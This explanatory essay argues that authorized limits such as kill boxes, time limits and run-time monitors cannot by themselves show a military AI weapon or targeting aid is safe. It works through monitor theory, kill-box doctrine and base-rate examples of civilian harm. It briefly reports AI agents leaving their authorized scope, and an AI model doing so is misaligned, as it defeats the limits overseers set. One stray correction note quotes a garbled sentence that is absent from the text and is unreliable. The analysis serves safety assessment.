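# Harm a defence AI can do inside its authorized limits

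## What an operating envelope is and what it is claimed to prove

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to identify targets, process surveillance data and advise commanders, and some weapons can select a target and attack it with no further human input. Militaries and their suppliers limit where a weapon may fly, how long it may search and what kinds of object it may attack, and they decide whether software may act or only advise. They often treat these restrictions as the reason the system is safe.

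Critics of that last step accept the restrictions but dispute the inference. Restrictions limit what a system can do but can still leave it able to cause grave harm, so somebody still has to show how it behaves within its authority. This argument has no single author or founding text, and draws on weapons policy, safety engineering, AI safety and human-factors research (the study of how people work with machines).

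In the first of two invented cases, a commander launches a loitering weapon, a drone that circles over an area until its sensors find a target and then attacks. The commander limits it to one hour of flight and to a kill box, a marked three-dimensional area in which forces may attack targets without further coordination. Inside the box, the weapon may attack anything that fits its target profile, the sensor pattern it treats as a target, which here is that of an armoured vehicle. US policy would class it as an autonomous weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that such weapons select and engage targets on their own once someone has activated them, whereas a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

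The second case is a targeting aid. An intelligence cell feeds it drone video and intercepted signals, and it gives an officer a ranked list of proposed targets. The officer approves or rejects each proposal, and a crew elsewhere carries out the strike. The aid has no connection to any weapon. It is a decision aid, meaning a system that may inform or recommend an action but may not carry it out.

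### The envelope and the containment argument

A system's operating envelope is the set of actions, places, times, targets and tools that people have authorized for it. For the loitering weapon, the envelope is the box, the hour, the target profile and the munitions on board. For the targeting aid, it is the data the software may read and the list it may write to.

Writers on civilian AI use nearly the same idea. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) proposes an "Agent Operating Envelope" for software agents in business, using a fictional bank as its example. The envelope lists permitted and prohibited actions, the approvals each action needs, the accounts and tools the agent can use, a time limit, and the conditions under which the agent must hand a matter to a person. The paper distinguishes the envelope from the software it governs, since the same language model can power an assistant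 that only reads records or an agent that changes them. An envelope describes what a system is permitted to do and gives little information about the system itself.

The containment argument is the claim that a system is safe because its design limits what it can do, whatever it would choose. Its appeal is that an inspector can check a limit without knowing what objective the software pursues or how it produces its outputs. To check the one-hour limit, engineers need to test only the clock and the mechanism that disarms the weapon when the hour is up, which they can do on a bench. If that mechanism is separate from the targeting software, the result holds whether the software is a page of hand-written rules or a neural network that nobody can interpret. It also holds after the supplier retrains the network, or if an enemy fools the sensors with decoys.

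A safety case that can't rely on limits has to rely on behavioural evidence, which is evidence from tests, trials or use about what a system chooses to do. That evidence is expensive to gather and never complete. Paul Scharre points out in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that as a system grows more complex, the possible interactions within it and with its surroundings become too numerous for anyone to verify its behaviour under all conditions. Evidence from use has gaps too. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Because of these gaps, an official who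 has to approve such a system has good reason to prefer a limit that a technician can test in an afternoon.

### What US policy requires

The main American rule on these weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. Its January 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires enough testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time frame, a geographic area and other relevant constraints, consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do this must end the engagement or get more operator input before continuing.

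A clock and a position fix are enough to check whether the weapon has kept to its limits on time and area, but no instrument on board can measure whether it is acting as the commander intends. A commander who sends the weapon after an armoured column does not intend it to hit a tractor on the same road, and whether it will do so depends on how it behaves. The rule's fallback has the same problem. A weapon can register that its hour is up and stop, but if it has mistaken a tractor for a tank, there may be nothing in its data to trigger a halt or a call to the operator.

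The sentence could be read more narrowly, with the phrase about intentions describing only the time frame and the area, so that the limits must be the ones the commander meant. Even on that reading, the directive requires more than staying within limits, because the preceding requirement is that weapons function as anticipated in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. The directive's stated purpose also includes reducing failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", which can happen while a weapon is well within its authorized time and area.

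[Correction to the paragraph above: the sentence beginning "I doubt-free certainty" is garbled and should read: "The grammar need not decide the matter, however, since the preceding requirement is that weapons function as anticipated in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt."]

The directive requires less review for weapons with narrow envelopes. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A weapon that defends a base or a crewed ship against sudden or saturating attack can skip that review if an operator supervises it and it engages only equipment, but it must still be tested. The officials must also review any modified version of an approved weapon if its targets or surroundings differ substantially from those they approved.

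The directive also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. A commander can exercise much of that judgment by setting the area and time limit for an attack, and the weapon then selects which objects in that area to hit.

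The targeting aid probably falls outside the directive, which excludes systems that are not weapon systems. Some analysts want to change this. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the software kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it) should count as a weapon system in its own right.

The January 2023 version of the directive may no longer be in force. It was still the latest in March 2026, but in June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, which put the deadline in early September. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending in July, and it is unconfirmed whether the department has issued it since. Congress may also add requirements. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate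 Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a bill that a Senate panel approved in 2026 would require systems to keep records of target selection data and logic, and behavioural evidence is built from such records.

### Breach and in-envelope harm

A breach is an action outside the operating envelope. For example, the loitering weapon crosses the edge of the box or attacks in the sixty-third minute, or the targeting aid gains access to a firing network and sends an order. In-envelope harm results from a choice that breaks none of the system's limits. Twenty minutes into its flight and well inside the box, the weapon attacks a bus whose heat and outline fit the target profile. The aid puts a family's house at the top of its list, the officer approves the proposal, and the crew destroys the house. An auditor reading the logs would find no breach in either case.

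Here, a system chooses when its limits leave two or more courses of action open and its own processing determines which one it takes. This definition does not depend on whether the system has a mind.

When a system breaches its limits, engineers can respond by strengthening them. The bus and house cases need a different remedy, because every limit held. Scharre defines a system as failing when it no longer behaves in accordance with its operator's intentions. This definition covers both kinds of event because it does not depend on whether the system crossed a boundary.

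In 2026, some AI agents left the scope their developers had authorized. The rest of the argument nevertheless assumes that every limit holds. This assumption favours the containment argument, and it isolates the harm that better enforcement of the same limits could not prevent.

### The counter-argument

With the limits intact, the case against relying on them alone has four steps:

1. The operating envelope contains more than one possible choice.
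2. At least one of those choices would do grave harm in circumstances that the system may meet.
3. The limits do not determine which choice the system makes.
4. A claim that the system is safe in that envelope therefore needs evidence about how it chooses.

The first premise is hard to deny for any useful system. A commander launches a loitering weapon because nobody knows in advance where the target will be, and an aid that could produce only one list would not help the officer.

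The second depends on the surroundings. Scharre thought in 2016 that forces could probably use autonomous weapons lawfully in a few situations, against military vehicles and in places without civilians, such as undersea, if they restricted the operation enough in time and space. That judgment depends heavily on the absence of civilians. If forces applied the same limits on area and time in a town, the worst harm those limits permit would be far greater.

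Most of the disagreement is likely to fall on the third premise. A defender of containment can propose adding "attack no civilians" to the weapon's limits, which would make the strike on the bus a breach. But limits were attractive because an inspector can test a boundary without studying the targeting software. To learn whether the weapon obeys the new rule, the inspector must find out how well it tells civilians from soldiers, and that takes behavioural evidence. It is clearer to treat the law of war and the commander's purpose as standards for judging what a system does inside its envelope, and to reserve the word "limit" for things like position, time and access to tools.

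The conclusion is only that the limits have not shown the weapon or the aid to be safe, not that either is dangerous. Limits still matter a good deal, because a safety claim needs less behavioural evidence when the worst case is less severe. Cuneo and colleagues reach a compatible position for business software. They require demonstrated technical support, permission, and an accountable person's decision to accept the remaining risk, and they add that none of these establishes the others. For an agent authorized to trade shares, which might trade far too much through poor reasoning or a misaligned objective, they prescribe caps on turnover and exposure together with stress tests.

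The one way out, which lies in the second premise, is for the worst outcome the envelope permits to be tolerable itself. Tolerable harm here means the expected harm per use that the responsible authority is willing to accept. Expected harm is an average over the possible outcomes, so it cannot exceed the harm of the worst one. If that worst harm is tolerable, the expected harm is too, however the system chooses, and nobody needs behavioural evidence to show it. A loitering weapon with an inert warhead over an empty test range may meet this condition.

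Anyone who takes this route has to count all the harm in the worst outcome, which for a weapon that can fire again means more than one mistaken shot. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing system could do before anyone can correct it. In his most extreme case, an autonomous weapon keeps attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. Other weapons of the same type may share the fault and fail at the same time. Cuneo and colleagues likewise say that a decision to authorize an agent should cover sequences of actions, simultaneous actions and total exposure.

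The targeting aid needs the same treatment, even though it cannot destroy anything by itself. Cuneo and colleagues observe that recommendations can have serious effects without the software executing anything. The aid's worst permitted outcome therefore includes the worst strike that an officer might approve because of what the aid put on the list.

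## How limits are enforced, and which harms they cannot rule out

The counter-argument depends on every limit holding. When nobody can fully predict what the software will do, something separate from it has to enforce the limits. Engineers usually use a run-time monitor, which checks each proposed action against fixed rules and blocks any that break them. Monitors can be very reliable on rules about position and time, but they are much weaker on rules about what a target is, or about what the system should have done and didn't.

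### From proposal to action

Suppose the commander launches the loitering weapon at 13:00, so its hour ends at 14:00. At 13:40 the targeting software finds an object that fits the target profile and proposes an attack. The proposal goes to the monitor before it reaches the flight controls. The monitor reads the time and the weapon's position and state, such as whether the operator has armed the warhead. Its rules require an aim point inside the polygon that outlines the kill box on the map, an impact before 14:00 and an armed warhead. If the proposal meets all three requirements, the monitor passes it unchanged. Otherwise the monitor blocks it or substitutes an action that engineers have already shown to be safe, such as circling in the middle of the box.

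An aircraft's monitor needs to be able to substitute its own commands, because a weapon flying fast towards the edge of its box will cross the edge if the monitor merely refuses further commands. F-16 fighters carry a monitor that can do this, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how it saved a student pilot who passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity in May 2016. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The system detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

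Run-time assurance is the general name for this technique. It splits control between a primary controller and an assurance mechanism. The primary controller, which may be a pilot or a neural network, pursues the task and proposes commands. The assurance mechanism takes each proposed command and the aircraft's state, then issues the command the aircraft will carry out, keeping as close to the proposed one as safety allows. Engineers write the limits as inequalities on measured quantities. If a wingman must stay at least 30 metres from the lead aircraft, the inequality is that the distance between them in metres, minus 30, is never below zero.

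An aircraft can satisfy the inequality now and still be unable to avoid violating it later. A wingman 31 metres away, for example, may be closing too fast to turn aside. The mechanism therefore has to keep the aircraft within a smaller safe set, the states from which it can still avoid a violation. Hobbs and colleagues work out this set for a vehicle heading straight for a wall. If the vehicle is a distance *d* from the wall and can brake at a rate *a*, its speed *v* is safe only while *v*² ≤ 2*ad*. With 8 metres left and braking of 1 metre per second squared, the highest safe speed is 4 metres per second, at which the vehicle stops just as it reaches the wall. At 5 metres per second, no command can prevent a collision. The loitering weapon can't stop in the air, so its monitor has to allow for its turning circle instead. The monitor must also allow for the length of the final dive. If the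 dive takes 20 seconds, it has to begin before 13:59:40.

The Simplex architecture, developed by the computer scientist Lui Sha, applies the same idea with a simple fallback. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) describes a complex controller that nobody can fully verify running beside a simple one that engineers have verified. A decision module predicts where each command from the complex controller would take the system, and switches to the simple controller if the command might make the system unstable. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software is new and sophisticated, but it should keep the aircraft within the range of flight that a secondary controller, which uses control laws from the older Boeing 747, can handle.

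Simplex normally requires engineers to trust both the decision module and the fallback. Mehmood (2021) describes a version in which they don't have to prove the fallback safe beforehand, because the decision module checks at runtime the sequence of commands that the fallback proposes.

Sha also explains that a program that sorts a list is easy to check, because a second program can confirm that the output is in order, but there may be no such test of correctness for a command to a physical system. Simplex's decision module therefore rejects only the commands that might lead to instability and gives the others "the benefit of doubt". It would allow a command to dive onto a bus if the dive was stable.

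In reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error from rewards, researchers call the monitor a shield. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the shield in advance from the safety rules and a simplified model of the surroundings. They treat the problem as a game against the surroundings, assume the worst possible response at every turn, and have the shield block any action that could make a later violation unavoidable. The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or correct any unsafe action it chooses, and in both cases it interferes as little as possible.

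*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on agents trained in a simulated grid with lava tiles. Without a shield, the agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept committing safety violations throughout training, so its reward was a poor guide to its safety. Agents with a shield committed only a few violations.

### What engineers can prove without sampling behaviour

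When a monitor of this kind works as designed, its guarantee covers every command the primary controller could issue, including commands nobody has seen it issue, which strongly supports the containment argument. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verification gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and that engineers needn't repeat it when they change that controller.

Testing alone could hardly match a proof that covers all commands, because tests can only sample them. Commercial aviation calls a failure "extremely improbable" if it happens about once in a billion flight hours, and a thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than a century to log that many. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) includes claims about run-time constraints among the narrow claims that mature methods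 could still support, even where broad claims about a system's behaviour fail.

The proof holds only under certain conditions. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a mathematical model is invalid if the real aircraft differs significantly from the model. Sha adds that the simple component must run on time and be protected from faults in the complex software. Engineers can check these conditions by examining the airframe, processors and wiring, without knowing what the targeting software would choose, which is the advantage claimed for containment.

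The guarantee covers only the rules written into the monitor, though, so its value depends on which rules a monitor can enforce. Hobbs and colleagues say that run-time assurance should add to some existing confidence in the primary controller, not replace it.

### Rules that a halting monitor can enforce

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gives the classic result on which rules a monitor can enforce. It considers a monitor that checks a program step by step and halts it when the next step would break a rule. Such a monitor has information only about the current run, and none about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances. Schneider proved that it can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties, which are rules of the form "this never happens".

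A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at some definite step, and nothing later can undo the violation. Formally, if a run σ breaks the rule, there is a step *i* such that every run that begins with the first *i* steps of σ also breaks it. "Never attack outside the polygon" is a safety property because an attack outside the polygon breaks the rule the moment it happens, whatever the system does afterwards. "Safety" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech, so a system can obey every safety property its designers wrote down and still kill the wrong people.

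A requirement that something good eventually happen is not a safety property. In Schneider's example, a customer has paid a seller for a service. A monitor can block every action by the seller's program except delivering the service, but the program can still comply by doing nothing. The rule "every customer who pays gets served" is never broken at a definite step, because the service might still arrive.

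Adding a deadline gives the failure a definite moment, so "serve the customer within ten seconds" is a safety property. A halting monitor still can't enforce it. Schneider observes that stopping a clock would not stop time, so the deadline passes whether or not the program is running. If the rule sets the limit in program steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program before it exceeds the limit, but the customer still isn't served.

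Some rules also depend on more than one run. Whether a program leaks a secret depends partly on what it would have printed if the secret had been different, which no single run can show. The standard for tolerable harm is an average over uses, so no single flight of the loitering weapon can meet or break it. A monitor can guarantee the average by enforcing a stricter rule, such as a cap on the worst outcome of each flight, but Schneider notes that a stricter rule may forbid acceptable runs, and at the extreme it forbids every run.

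Schneider's result made precise a conclusion from John Rushby's *Kernels for Safety?* (1989). Rushby asked whether the kind of small trusted component that protects secure computers could also keep a system safe. He concluded that it could guarantee that "certain faults of commission will not occur".

### Monitors that insert or hold back actions

Practical monitors often do more than halt a program. In *Edit Automata* (2003), Walker, Bauer and Ligatti analysed monitors that can also suppress a program's actions or insert others. Schneider had considered monitors that replace a forbidden step with an acceptable one, and thought this made no important difference. But a monitor that can suppress an action can also release it later. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker proved in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) that this lets monitors enforce some rules that are not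 safety properties.

The stronger monitor provisionally accepts the program's actions but keeps them from taking effect until the sequence so far satisfies the rule, then releases them all. Databases handle transactions similarly. Ligatti and colleagues consider a rule that a program which does anything must eventually carry out an audit. A monitor that can only halt the program can't enforce this rule, because a program that hasn't yet carried out an audit might still do so later. The stronger monitor holds everything back until the audit takes place, and if it never does, none of the program's actions take effect.

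A monitor could help with the targeting aid. If the software proposes a target before estimating how many civilians are nearby, the monitor could hold the proposal until the estimate is ready, so that the officer always sees the two together. But the monitor could not check whether the estimate was accurate.

In theory, if every run eventually ends, as a one-hour flight does, monitors extended in this way can enforce any rule that a computer can decide and that a system doing nothing would satisfy. The practical obstacles come from the proof's assumptions, several of which Ligatti and colleagues state themselves. A monitor can't hold back an action whose effect depends on the outside world. In their example, it can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, see what the program does with the reply and then decide that the email should never have gone out. A missile launch is harder still.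 Delay can also change what an action does. If the monitor releases a strike on a moving vehicle thirty seconds late, the strike may hit something else. A monitor also can't insert an action that it has no means of performing.

The requirement that a computer can decide the rule causes the most trouble for weapons.

### A polygon and a civilian vehicle

Two rules for the loitering weapon, "attack only inside this polygon and before 14:00" and "never attack a civilian vehicle", are safety properties in Schneider's sense. A halting monitor could enforce either rule if it had the information needed to determine whether an attack would break it.

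The polygon rule depends on coordinates and a time. The monitor takes the aim point, draws a line from it in any direction and counts how many sides of the polygon the line crosses. An odd number means the point is inside. It then adds the seconds to impact to the current time and compares the result with 14:00. Engineers can prove that this short code gives the right answer for every point and time. The monitor needs to work out the aim point from its own instruments, because if it relied on the targeting software's figure, it would be no more reliable than that software.

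The remaining errors come from the instruments. If the position fix can be off by ten metres, engineers can draw the polygon in the monitor's memory more than ten metres inside the real one. If an enemy jams the satellite signal, the monitor can block all attacks until it has a fix again. A convincing false signal is more dangerous, and guarding against it requires comparing readings from independent instruments. All this equipment has to be tested, but none of the tests involve sampling the targeting software's choices. The size of the polygon and the amount of explosive the weapon carries are policy decisions, which the monitor does not evaluate.

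Sensors can record a vehicle's shape, heat and speed, but no instrument can measure whether it is civilian, because that depends on who is using it and for what. To apply the rule, the monitor needs a classifier, which is software that learns from examples to assign labels such as "bus" or "armoured vehicle" to sensor data. The monitor then contains the same kind of component as the targeting software it is meant to check. People can find out how often the classifier mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle at dusk, in rain or with luggage on the roof only by testing it on a large number of vehicles. The safety case must include this behavioural evidence about the monitor for the same reason that it must include such evidence about the targeting software.

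*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) notes that the standard shielding method assumes the shield is accurate. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) moves further from hand-written rules by basing the shield on data and updating it as new data arrive. This may be the only practical option when nobody can write down a model of the surroundings, but what the shield permits then depends on which examples are in the data.

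A second classifier can still be worth having. Suppose, with invented figures, that the targeting software wrongly proposes an attack on a civilian vehicle in one flight out of 50, and that the monitor fails to block one in 20 of those proposals. The weapon then attacks a civilian vehicle in one flight out of 1,000. But the one-in-20 figure has to be measured on vehicles the targeting software misidentified, not on civilian vehicles in general. If both classifiers learned from similar pictures and use the same heat camera, the monitor will probably misidentify the same vehicles, and the true rate could be close to one in 50. The system's safety now depends on evidence about the monitor, which is a little more complicated to gather because testers have to run the two classifiers together on difficult cases.

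Designers can work around this by replacing the rule with a measurable one, such as "attack only objects that transmit on this radar frequency". The monitor can check a frequency almost as easily as a position, but it is then uncertain whether only military vehicles transmit on that frequency. Schneider illustrates the same gap with a rule that a program must not send messages after reading a file. The formal rule matches the intention only if whoever wrote it has found every way the program can send a message, including those "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. Proving that the monitor enforces the formal rule doesn't show that the rule matches the intention.

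Commercial AI has the same problem. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) define an agent's envelope to include safety properties and financial regulations as well as permitted actions. A run complies only if every step satisfies all of them. This definition is exact and makes "compliant" mean much more, but it also makes compliance much harder to show, because a computer can't judge whether an agent has applied a regulation correctly as simply as it can look up a permission. Tuan and Sanyal therefore use simulated test cases. In their pilot, the cases generated by their method covered 48.3% of the regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% for a common alternative.

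### Harm by omission

A missile-defence battery tracks an incoming missile but does not fire, and the missile hits a barracks. A warning aid receives signs of an attack but issues no warning. Neither system has broken a prohibition. Both cases are in-envelope harm, because the systems' limits allowed them either to act or not to act.

Tuan and Sanyal report a real, less violent example. They ran an agent at a Vietnamese bank to screen new customers for money laundering. The agent ran in shadow mode, alongside the real process without controlling it. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a faulty rule for converting names into plain Roman letters dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. No check on the agent's permissions would have caught this, since a screening agent must be allowed to let customers through.

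Monitors are poorly suited to preventing failures to act, and can even cause them. When a monitor can't establish that something is allowed, it usually blocks the action. That suits a loitering weapon, which does little direct harm if it doesn't attack. But if a missile battery's monitor wrongly blocks an interception, the people in the barracks are no better off than if the battery had never tried. The theory also favours inaction. Ligatti and colleagues require that a system that takes no action satisfy every rule they consider, and their monitors intervene only when a program attempts an action, so they have nothing to edit if it attempts none.

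A rule that requires action is the obvious remedy, and it sometimes works very well. The F-16's collision-avoidance system follows one. The unconscious student had given no dangerous command for it to block, and it saved him by pulling up when he failed to. This was possible because instruments could measure the aircraft's height and path, so the trigger needed no judgement. Pulling up was also clearly right when the alternative was hitting the ground, and the system had access to the flight controls.

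A missile battery meets those conditions only in part. "Fire at anything falling towards the base at more than 1,500 metres per second" is a workable rule, since radar measures speed and course, and few objects that move that way are harmless. But a slow attack drone can look much like a light aircraft on radar. A rule to fire at every slow object approaching the base would sooner or later shoot down a civilian aircraft, and a rule that exempted civilian aircraft would again need a classifier to identify them. The monitor would also need authority to launch, because halting the battery's software doesn't stop an incoming missile. That authority would effectively make the monitor a second weapon, whose own mistakes could kill people.

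Sometimes neither firing nor holding fire is safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) covers situations in which every available action carries some risk. Its shield compares each action with the safest one available and blocks those that are riskier by more than a set margin, so the safest action is always allowed. An air-defence battery could use the same method, but it would need the probability that the object on the radar is a missile and the probability that an interceptor would hit somebody else. Those estimates have to come from trials and past use, and the shield's decisions can only be as reliable as the estimates.

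A rule could give the warning aid five seconds to forward any detection it scores above 0.7. A monitor that can send messages itself could enforce this, at least for detections the aid has scored. But the rule doesn't apply if the aid gives a real attack a score of 0.1. A compulsory status report every minute would reveal a crash, but a working aid that had missed the attack would still report that all was well. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. With the threshold at zero, the aid must forward everything it has scored, and the officer has to search through all of it by hand, which is the work the aid was supposed to save.

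## What a weapon still decides inside a kill box

A monitor can keep the loitering weapon inside its polygon and stop it attacking after 14:00. But under US doctrine, a kill box does not make everything inside it a permitted target, and whoever fires still makes the decisions most likely to kill the wrong people.

### What a kill box permits

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual *Joint Fire Support* (2019) covers how the American services support one another with air strikes, artillery and missiles. It classes the kill box as a permissive measure, which is a line or area that commanders draw on a map to speed up attacks. Normally, a pilot who spots a target on ground where an army commander's troops are fighting needs that commander's approval to attack it, and may need a controller to direct the strike. Inside a kill box, the pilot needs neither. The box is also restrictive, because it keeps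 other aircraft and friendly troops out and separates the attacking aircraft from friendly artillery fire.

Both sides of the measure concern a commander's own forces. Fillman and DeFore (2022), in *Kill Box Update 2022*, write that a kill box is meant to represent coordination the services have already completed, so that forces can attack quickly. The commander has settled in advance where friendly troops, aircraft and shells will be, so the pilot doesn't have to ask again.

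Kill boxes can be very large. *Kill Box Update* (Neuenswander, Bielinski and Smith, 2008) describes those used in the 1991 Gulf War as cells of a map grid, about 30 nautical miles long and slightly less wide, in which aircraft hunted ground forces and moving targets. At Kuwait's latitude, each covered more than 2,500 square kilometres, enough to contain several towns. A 2005 manual separated the kill box from the map grid and introduced two types. A blue box permits attacks from the air, while a purple box also permits artillery, usually with a minimum altitude for the aircraft and a maximum height for the shells.

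Designating a kill box does not determine what counts as a target inside it. The Joint Chiefs' manual states in bold type that the designation is "not authorization to fire indiscriminately into the area". Attacks in the box should still comply with the law of war and with the rules of engagement, the orders that define when and at what a force may fire. The manual uses almost the same sentence for free-fire areas, which any weapon may fire into without further coordination with the headquarters that set them up.

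The duty to identify targets also remains. Kill boxes support interdiction, which means attacking enemy forces before they reach the battle, and crews on such missions often find their targets only after take-off. The manual says they may have minutes instead of days, but it still requires positive identification and a check that the target meets the criteria for attack. It also says a single aircrew may carry out every step of the kill chain, including the decision to engage.

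The entry on kill boxes addresses harm to civilians only by requiring compliance with the rules of engagement and the law of war. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Staff can also protect particular places by following the manual's instructions to review the no-strike list, which names things forces may not attack, and to draw matching protective measures on the map. A no-fire area around a hospital is a rule about coordinates, so the weapon's monitor could enforce it as reliably as it enforces the edge of the box. But a no-fire area protects only what the staff knew about beforehand, so they can't use one to protect a bus without knowing which road it will take.

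### When the shooter is a machine

Doctrine therefore leaves identification, the rules of engagement and the weighing of civilian harm with the shooter. This is straightforward for an aircrew, who are looking at the target. With an autonomous weapon, the people who have these duties are no longer the ones observing the target. Directive 3000.09 places the legal duties on the people who authorize, direct or operate the weapon. For the loitering weapon, those people have finished their work by 13:00, and at 13:40 only the targeting software is examining the vehicle on the road.

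Before launch, the commander can use reconnaissance to choose an hour and an area with little civilian traffic, but can't identify a vehicle that nobody has found yet. Whether the commander meets the duty to identify targets therefore depends on a prediction that the weapon will distinguish armoured vehicles from other vehicles in that place and weather, and the prediction is only as good as the behavioural evidence behind it. Commanders could drop the extra coordination inside a kill box because they expected a competent shooter to enter it, so the kill box can't be cited as proof that the weapon is safe.

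Asking for trials of targeting software extends a practice that air forces already use with pilots. Aircrews misidentify targets too, and a supplier might fairly object that nobody demands proof that a pilot is safe. But air forces do collect evidence about pilots through years of training, check flights and exercises, and they withdraw those who fail.

A crew can also learn that the situation has changed. Fillman and DeFore describe a 2021 test of the services' command systems, which confirmed that staff must still track each kill box's status by hand. If friendly troops advance sooner than planned, the headquarters can close the box and tell the crews by radio. A weapon without a data link will keep operating as if the box were open. Its one-hour limit has to replace the radio call, so the commander must be confident at launch that the box will stay clear of friendly troops until 14:00.

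Within the authorized area and time, the weapon selects which object to attack. It may have a tank and a tractor in view, or two tanks, one of them parked beside a clinic. Either tank fits the target profile, which includes nothing about clinics.

The weapon also selects when to strike. A tank that is next to a crowded bus at 13:40 may be alone in open country at 13:43. Waiting could spare the passengers, but it could also let the tank escape, and a pilot would weigh the two. Software that makes the weapon dive as soon as it has a match also sets a timing policy, even if its programmers never thought of it as one.

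The weapon also selects the aim point. A few metres can determine whether the blast goes into a field or through the wall of a house, and a rule that the aim point must lie inside the kill box permits both.

A weapon that destroys itself when it attacks can strike only once, but a missile battery or a group of loitering weapons in the same box can strike several times. If the loitering weapons have no radio contact with one another, none can register that another has already destroyed the target. They may all dive on the same tank, or the later ones may find only a burning wreck and turn to the next-best match, which could be a tractor.

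Finally, the weapon can decide not to attack, and sometimes the law requires this. If the crew of an armoured vehicle stop, climb out and raise their hands in surrender, the law of war protects them. But the vehicle still fits the target profile, because its shape and heat have not changed. Unless someone has built and tested software to detect surrender, the weapon will attack.

### Ten military vehicles among a thousand

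A weapon's choice of what to attack does the most damage when civilians greatly outnumber military targets. In an invented example, a kill box contains 10 military vehicles and 1,000 civilian ones, and a group of weapons with plenty of munitions examines each vehicle once. The targeting software detects 95% of the military vehicles and mistakes 1% of the civilian ones for military vehicles. The weapons attack every vehicle the software identifies as military.

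On average, the weapons attack 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 military vehicles and 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 civilian ones. Slightly more than half the attacks are on civilian vehicles, even though the software correctly classifies 99% of the civilian vehicles it examines. The monitor from the previous section would pass every attack, because each one is inside the box and the hour, and the software judged each target to match the profile.

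If a kill box contains *M* military vehicles and *C* civilian ones, and the software has a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the share of attacks that hit civilians is about *fC* / (*dM* + *fC*). The limits on area and time affect *M* and *C*, but only loosely, because the commander doesn't control the traffic. The rates *d* and *f* depend on how the software behaves and can't be worked out from the limits. The table shows what happens when some of these numbers change.

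| Vehicles in the box | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Correct attacks | Wrong attacks | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 military, 1,000 civilian | 95% | 1% | 9.5 | 10 | 51% |
| 10 military, 20 civilian | 95% | 1% | 9.5 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 0 military, 1,000 civilian | 95% | 1% | 0 | 10 | 100% |
| 10 military, 1,000 civilian | 70% | 0.1% | 7 | 1 | 13% |

In the second row the same software does well in a nearly empty box. A supplier who tested it only in a desert would have accurate results, but they would be a poor guide to how it performs in a town. In the third row the intelligence is stale. The armoured column left before the weapons arrived, so every attack is a mistake, although neither the box nor the software has changed. In the last row engineers have made the software abstain more often. This prevents nine of the ten wrong attacks, but the software now misses three of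 the ten military vehicles on each flight, up from one every two flights. If the commander wants to keep the 95% detection rate and have no more than one attack in 20 hit civilians, the false-alarm rate must fall to 0.05%, or one civilian vehicle in 2,000.

If a single loitering weapon meets the vehicles in random order and dives on the first match, it has about an even chance of hitting a military one. Having only one warhead limits the harm to one mistake, which is a real advantage, but a commander who launches 20 such weapons in succession gets the same result as in the first row.

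Assuming that the software examines each vehicle only once understates the false alarms. A weapon that circles for an hour will pass over the same road several times. If its errors on each pass were independent, three passes would raise the expected number of civilian vehicles that trigger a false alarm from 10 to almost 30. The errors probably aren't independent, since a bus that looks harmless on the first pass will usually look harmless on the third, so the true figure would lie between the two. For the same reason, a rule requiring a match on two passes would prevent fewer wrong attacks than it would if the errors were independent.

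### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small fixed-wing Russian drone exploded in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, killing three civilians. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reported for the New York Times that people had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Once it was close, its onboard software picked the exact target, most likely the station's propane tanks. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with self-targeting AI.

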